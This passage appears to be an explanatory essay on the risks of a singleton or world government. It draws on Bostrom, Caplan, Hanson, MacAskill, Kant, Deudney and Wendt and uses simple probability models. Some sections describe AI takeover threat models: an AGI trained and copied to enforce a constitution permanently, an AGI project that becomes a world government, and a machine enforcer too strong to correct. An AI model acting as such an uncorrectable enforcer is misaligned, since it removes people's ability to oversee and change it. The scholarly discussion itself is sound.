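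He imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. Monitoring of waste water and social media has helped stop two earlier outbreaks. Most buildings filter their air, pocket testers can recognise the virus a day after scientists identify it, and any modern hospital can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends within two months, although only about 60 per cent of people follow the basic advice to wear masks when a tester finds the virus and stay at home if infected.

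A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Filters cut that by half, and 60 per cent of people take precautions that reduce the spread from them by 70 per cent. Each case then leads to

3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87

new cases, so the outbreak dies out although 40 per cent of people did nothing. Without such defences, everyone in the world who could release a virus would have to refrain. With them, it is enough that most people take precautions. Good defences can therefore turn a danger that needs every party to cooperate into one that needs only most of them.

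But they may not be good enough. If each case would normally infect eight people, the same precautions would reduce that only to about 2.3, and the outbreak would keep growing. Bostrom favours developing protective technology before dangerous technology, but says this cannot solve problems in which destruction has a lasting advantage over defence. For example, he thinks there may never be adequate protection against nuclear explosions. People have usually built defences after seeing the harm, as they did with smog, and they might not get that chance with a sufficiently destructive weapon.

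Buterin partly agrees. He writes that where defence is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. He also accepts that defences against superintelligent AI might not be ready in time. If legal liability for harm were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. To make this possible, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies each signed an approval every week. The bodies could not approve one user's chips without approving everyone's, which would make it hard to exempt a favoured company or army.

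That scheme would be a small world authority with only one power and no police of its own. It would depend on governments to require the special chips and on inspectors to check for other chips. Any one of the three bodies could shut down the world's AI centres by mistake or as blackmail. Buterin calls the scheme a temporary measure, because a task that takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

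## What would a singleton put at risk, and could a limited world authority avoid it?

Bostrom, who did the most to argue for a singleton, also made much of the argument against one. He warns that if a singleton went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad too. The severity of the harm would depend on whether the civilisation could recover.

### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

Any government can go bad, but Bostrom lists several ways in which other countries now limit the damage. They may overtake the badly governed country or intervene in it. Some of its people can leave, new technology reaches it from abroad, and reformers can point to societies that work better. About 3 million people left East Germany before it closed the border in Berlin in 1961. Deng Xiaoping visited Singapore in 1978, saw what foreign investment had done there, and soon began to let it into China. People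 under a bad singleton would have no other society to move to or compare with their own.

The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, also objects that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving to another country. It adds that voters already know too little to judge their national governments well, and that a world government would make this problem worse.

Over a very long period, a government's ability to recover matters more than a low chance of going bad. The table assumes that a government starts out good and that its chances of going bad and of recovering stay the same from century to century.

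| | Chance of going bad, per century | Chance of recovering, per century | Chance that it is bad after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state among rivals | 10% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| A singleton that cannot recover | 10% | 0% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| A careful singleton that cannot recover | 1% | 0% | 10% | 63% |
| A careful singleton that sometimes recovers | 1% | 4% | 8% | 20% |

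For about 2,200 years, the careful singleton in the third row is less likely to be bad than the state among rivals, and after that it is more likely to be. But these figures leave out the irreversible dangers of rivalry. If independent powers had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a war that nobody survived, they would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying themselves within a thousand years.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, so that people could still see alternatives. But the singleton would decide how much those societies could differ, and a bad one would have a strong reason to end this variety. Bostrom also expects some singletons to lose efficiency through extra layers of bureaucracy, though he warns against assuming that all of them would be rigid and unimaginative.

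### A tyranny that can afford to stagnate

To consider how long a bad world government might last, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks in *The totalitarian threat* whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended quickly because such regimes always do, or because the world was lucky. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he explains why he suspects luck. Military defeat ended Hitler's regime after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng let the Chinese live more normally after Mao's death. A totalitarian regime can therefore last only if new leaders continue its policies.

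Caplan thinks rival countries make such successors hard to produce. A regime that cuts its future leaders off from the outside world falls behind its rivals, but leaders who see how people live elsewhere may lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could cut its future leaders off and accept the stagnation that followed.

North Korea supports part of this argument. One family has ruled it for three generations by keeping out foreign news. Its economy has fallen far behind South Korea's, but its weapons protect it from the usual consequences.

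Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The two estimates cover different periods and possibilities, and neither is based on much data.

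Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about other disasters could lead countries to unite, and that unification could prove the greater threat, though he says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. A commenter on his 2005 post argued that governments already ignore constitutional limits and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave. Another commenter, Herb Kahler, replied that a world government would lack the foreign enemies that would-be despots often use to justify emergency powers.

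### Decay without competition

Robin Hanson worries that a world government might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares systems that improve with age and systems that deteriorate. Large software programs deteriorate because each change makes their parts depend more on one another, until the programs are too hard to change and someone has to replace them. Legal codes also grow more tangled with time. Older firms tend to grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Biospheres and industries with many competing firms, by contrast, keep producing new things even as individual organisms and firms die.

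Hanson asks which group a world government would belong to. If it resembled a single firm or program, the whole world might decay with it, and nobody outside could build a replacement. He later cited a study of pre-modern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Those states had outside enemies, so the study cannot show how a state without outside enemies would age.

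A singleton might slow the decay by reforming itself, much as the emperor Justinian had lawyers reorganise Roman law in the sixth century. Hanson also wonders whether it would be enough to keep a world government simple, with few parts that depend on one another.

A government can decay for a long time if nobody is able to replace it, so decay is compatible with Caplan's fear of a tyranny that lasts. Hanson noted on Overcoming Bias that a world government without outside threats could preserve itself even if it did harm, although it might also promise more than it could deliver. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he later added the opposite worry, that a world government might work well and pursue bad goals.

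### Could a singleton run its own experiments?

A singleton might avoid decay if it could reproduce the variety of approaches that rivals provide now. Rivals try different things partly because they disagree about what will work. The king of Portugal refused to pay for Columbus's voyage, but the rulers of Spain eventually agreed to. Portugal's experts correctly believed that Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, yet the voyage brought Spain an empire.

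If each of ten rulers independently has a 20 per cent chance of backing a strange but valuable idea, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them will, compared with 20 per cent under a single ruler. Dividing the decision among ten agencies does not help if they all judge ideas by the same criteria.

A central authority can still organise a lot of variety. China opened special economic zones in 1980 and copied their successful policies elsewhere. In 2019, one team at the AI company DeepMind trained a program called AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II by making many versions of it compete in a league. A singleton could also share each success immediately and avoid repeating failures. Rival firms often repeat each other's failures because they keep them secret. With enough computing power, a singleton might gather the local knowledge that the economist Friedrich Hayek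 thought no central planner could have.

A singleton would find it harder to allow experiments that it believed were mistakes. In 1978, farmers in the Chinese village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land among their households. This was illegal, and no planner had proposed it. Their harvest rose sharply, local officials protected them, and within a few years the government had extended similar arrangements to most of the countryside.

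To get the same benefit, a singleton would have to give some groups resources and let them judge success by their own standards, even when they seemed to be failing. The more independence it gave them, the more easily they might become its rivals. A very intelligent singleton might manage this better than any human government has, but if it misunderstood something important, all the experiments it chose could share the error.

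### Lock-in after advanced AI

Past rulers died, and their successors often had other ideas. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people can, may remove this limit. A dominant power could make a set of rules last indefinitely in four steps:

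- It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
- It gives the AGI the means to do so, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution.
- It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
- It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions have kept the same goals.

Rulers might also stop ageing or copy their minds into computers. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If rulers could choose the preferences of new citizens, digital or biological, they could design loyal citizens who would never rebel and so would not need to be watched.

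A regime would not need all these powers at the start. Leaders who were secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If a regime had a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first period, and better technology halved that chance in each new period, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. If the chance of falling stayed at 10 per cent, the regime would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, since each period is twice as long as the last.

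Lock-in could also happen without a singleton. MacAskill notes that if star systems were easy to defend, whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely, and that two countries could build AGI systems to enforce a permanent treaty. Lock-in can also protect good institutions. He thinks the framers of the American constitution might turn out to have preserved some of their liberal values for an extremely long time. But he expects that people likely to become world dictators would be crueller than average, and that nobody could make them listen to arguments against their views.

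### Why permanence might be impossible

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any regime could be permanent. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, he argues that as long as people reproduce with variation, natural selection will favour those who are better at resisting or exploiting the regime, and that the rulers' descendants will change too. An AI ruler with fixed goals could not adapt as people evolved new ways to resist or exploit the regime. If it could change its goals, it might keep up, but then the regime would not stay the same.

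A commenter named Jackson replied that the regime might genetically engineer people to be docile, control who had children, or read minds so well that gradual changes in its subjects made no difference. Jackson also pointed out that animal bodies have controlled their own cells for hundreds of millions of years, although some cells still escape that control and become cancers. Miller answered that many of these measures would benefit the rulers little, since a regime with such technology could automate the work it wanted from people. He suggested that extinction might then be the more realistic danger.

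Natural selection also works slowly. If an inherited tendency to resist gave people 1 per cent more surviving children, it would take about 460 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. At 25 years a generation, that is more than 11,000 years, about twice as long as recorded history. The regime could install new surveillance equipment in a few years. Miller may be right that no tyranny can be eternal, but one that lasted 10,000 years would still be disastrous. Selection might be much faster among digital minds, because they could copy themselves quickly.

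### Factions

Competition could also return within a singleton. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to block internal threats to its existence, but people could still compete to control it. Hanson expects that as outside threats fade, world politics will involve more internal conflict and more effort to win favours from the government.

The Roman Empire had no rival of equal strength in AD 193, when the emperor's guards murdered him and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus, who promised each guard 25,000 sesterces. He ruled for 66 days before a general with a larger army replaced him. Such a contest favours whoever puts the most into winning power, much as Hanson's race into space rewards putting the most into speed.

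Elections could have a similar effect if voters could copy themselves. Suppose digital citizens start with 1 per cent of the votes and double their numbers every year, while the rest of the population stays the same. They would have a majority within seven years. Other groups would have to copy themselves just as fast or lose power, and average income would fall as it does in Bostrom's scenario.

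Unlike independent states, a singleton can make rules for the contest among its factions. It could ban private armies, limit copying and protect the losers' property. National governments already do much of this, and most political parties survive defeat. But control of a singleton would be worth more than control of any country, because the winners might never have to face another election, so factions would have more reason to break the rules.

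### War on the way to unity

Bostrom points out that trying to create a singleton by force could be destructive and dangerous if the opponents were powerful. In the late 1940s, Bertrand Russell suggested that the Western powers threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and nobody could know whether it would give in.

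Opponents of a singleton could also attack before they were threatened. In Fearon's account of shifting power, a state may fight now to avoid the terms a much stronger rival would impose later. A plan for world unity could give every state outside it that motive.

Suppose that forming a singleton carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophic war, but lowers the annual risk afterwards from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. For the first 26 years, the world would be less likely to have avoided such a war with the singleton than without it. After that, it would be more likely to have avoided one. If forming the singleton carried a 40 per cent risk, this change would take about 127 years. The people alive at the start would face most of the danger, and later generations would get most of the benefit.

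This is a much stronger argument against conquest than against union by consent. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton could sometimes be dangerous too.

### Kant, Deudney and Wendt

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a federation of free states that would renounce war with one another but keep their own governments. He thought that reason pointed towards a world republic, but that states would refuse to join one. He also feared a single power that absorbed the others. Laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, he argued, so such a power would become a "soulless despotism" that crushed what was good in people and then collapsed into anarchy. This is something like Caplan's tyranny followed by Hanson's decay.

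Kant's federation could not force its members to obey. To keep the peace, he relied partly on citizens, who would be reluctant to vote for wars they had to fight and pay for, and partly on trade. The record since then gives him some support, because established democracies have rarely, if ever, fought one another. But peaceful trading republics can still compete in the slow way that worries Bostrom, and Kant's federation could not stop that.

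Interest in world government revived in the early 2000s. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) distinguishes scholars who envision a formal world state from those who argue for something much looser. The political scientist Daniel Deudney belongs to the second group. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection both from anarchy, where nobody restrains violence, and from a hierarchy whose ruler is unrestrained. He proposes a system in which members restrain one another and none can dominate the rest.

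Deudney's main example is the American union between 1787 and the Civil War. The federal government had courts and could levy taxes, but its peacetime army was small, the states kept their own militias, and several branches shared power. He thinks nuclear weapons have made the whole world as dangerously interdependent as those states were. He favours restraints on the weapons themselves, because a central power that controlled them would be another danger.

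The American balance that Deudney admires lasted only about 70 years. In 1861 the states went to war over slavery and secession. More than 600,000 soldiers died, and the federal government came out of the war much stronger. Deudney's system also depends on its members having roughly comparable strength, and competition can make them unequal.

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that such halfway arrangements will eventually become a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He thinks the main cause is a struggle for recognition. People and groups want others to accept them as equals, and will fight if they are denied this. As weapons grow more destructive, even strong states find it too dangerous to leave others dissatisfied. An arrangement that denies some groups recognition is unstable,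 so change continues until everyone has secure and equal standing, which in his view requires a world state.

Shannon and Wendt (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, debate the five stages by which Wendt expects a world state to form. In the first, states recognise no limits on violence. In the second, they form a society and respect one another's right to exist. Next comes a world society whose members settle disputes peacefully, then collective defence against any aggressor, and finally the world state. Wendt allows that progress may stop or reverse for a time.

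Shannon objects that Wendt's theory leaves too little room for human choice because it treats the outcome as fixed. People could also respond to dangerous weapons with stable deterrence, or destroy themselves before a world state formed. Even if Wendt is right, his world state might not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Wendt thinks countries could keep their own armies, provided that those armies answered to a common authority, and countries with armies might still be able to break away.

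### A singleton with only a few rules

Bostrom's version of limited authority is a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. It could stop anyone from starting a war or building certain weapons, and leave everything else to existing governments. People could keep their own laws and ways of life, which would preserve some of the variety and competition that Hanson values.

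Such a machine could deal with some of Bostrom's four problems much more easily than others. A ban on attack would remove much of the reason for arms races, and a law on property in space would slow the rush for unclaimed stars. Preventing slow evolution towards worthless or miserable lives would require more. Bostrom's earlier paper suggested doing this by taxing some kinds of agent, subsidising others and banning the most dangerous. An authority that did all this would control who could prosper and which minds could exist, so it would hardly be minimal. Forethought's model of shared goods also favoured governments with the power to tax.

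A short list of rules would also go out of date, as Bostrom's universal moral code would, unless the machine could add rules. If it could, its only limit would be its own judgement or that of the people who instructed it. Forethought warns that a world that at first committed only to minimal moral norms could end up with much more extensive lock-in.

### An authority that nobody planned

The choice of a world authority might come suddenly. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone intending it. Whoever runs the project decides what its AI systems will obey. If those systems rapidly improve themselves, the project might soon be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from catching up. Whether to share this power would be up to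 the people running the project.

MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody knows whether AI progress will be that fast or that concentrated. Other countries might also force a leading government to share its AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. If the possibility is serious, though, they think it strengthens the case for certain safeguards:

- A coalition of democratic governments runs the project, because company boards have no experience of governing political power.
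- Each member has a fixed share of the votes, weighted by size, so that no country can gain control by rapidly increasing its population.
- The arrangement expires after a set number of years, and the members then negotiate a permanent one.
- Countries outside the coalition receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the technology or attack.

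They do not claim this is the best plan overall. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project but raises concerns about poor decisions, bureaucracy and concentrated power.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple model of the first safeguard. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, four leaders who must all agree have a 0.16 per cent chance (0.2⁴) of seizing power together. Extending the model to other voting rules reveals a drawback.

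| Leaders who must agree, out of four | Chance that enough would-be autocrats can seize power | Chance that would-be autocrats can block other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.16% | 59% |
| Three | 2.7% | 18% |
| Two | 18% | 2.7% |

Rules that make it hard to seize power also make it easier for bad leaders to obstruct the authority's proper work. The figures also depend on leaders going bad independently. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on the forum, pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. Voters might treat national elections as contests for control of the world authority, and one movement could win everywhere. If there were a 5 per cent chance of an authoritarian movement winning in all four countries, the coalition's risk would be at least 5 per cent, however many leaders had to agree.

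The model for the temporary arrangement is Intelsat, an international organisation that Forethought describes as proof that several governments can build a strategically important technology together. Its members signed an interim agreement in 1964 that gave the United States a majority of the votes, then replaced it in 1973 with a permanent one that reduced American control. But the leaders of an AGI project might be able to ignore the date their powers expired, whereas the United States could not have used Intelsat's satellites to rule the other members.

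### Can an authority stay limited?

A world authority can force its strongest member to obey only if it can defeat that member. To remain limited, it must also be weaker than the members that would resist it if it went too far. In a world of ten states, each with a strength of 1, an authority with a strength of 3 could defeat any one or two of them, but not all ten. But if it persuaded four states to take its side, the authority and its allies would have a combined strength of 7 against the other six. To keep the authority limited, members would have to see an abuse of power as a threat to all of them, even when it hurt only a few.

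New technology could upset this balance. A surprise attack that disabled the members' forces would make their combined strength irrelevant, so the authority must not be able to carry one out. It must also not control the information members would use to detect abuse. The global surveillance that Bostrom considers as a way to stop the use of easily made weapons would give the authority much of that control, unless several independent bodies ran the surveillance.

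Existing institutions have gained power at very different rates. The United Nations Charter of 1945 provided for members to make troops available to the Security Council, but they never signed the necessary agreements, and the council still has no army. The US federal government could raise taxes and soldiers itself, and its spending has grown from about 3 per cent of national output before the First World War to about 23 per cent today. American voters chose much of this growth, and they can still remove the people in charge. The European Union has also gained many powers since six countries agreed to pool their coal and steel industries in 1951, but it has no army and could not have stopped Britain from leaving in 2020.

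Time limits have had mixed success. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers, some of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing several of them until 2020, when it let them lapse. The limit eventually worked because investigators could not extend their own powers.

A machine enforcer might stay within its limits more reliably than officials do. Its builders could train it to refuse any order outside a short list, including their own. They would need to be sure the training had worked, since the machine would be stronger than anyone who tried to correct it. They would also have to decide who could amend the list. A mistake in the list would be permanent if nobody could amend it, but if three-quarters of the members could, they could turn the machine against the rest.

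Deudney's kind of mutual restraint avoids this risk by leaving members able to overthrow the authority together. Such an authority is not a singleton, because it lacks the first of Bostrom's two powers, the ability to prevent threats to its own supremacy. It also may not last long enough to stop competition that takes thousands of years. Its members could overthrow it even if it governed well, and those who expected to win the competition that followed would have a reason to try.
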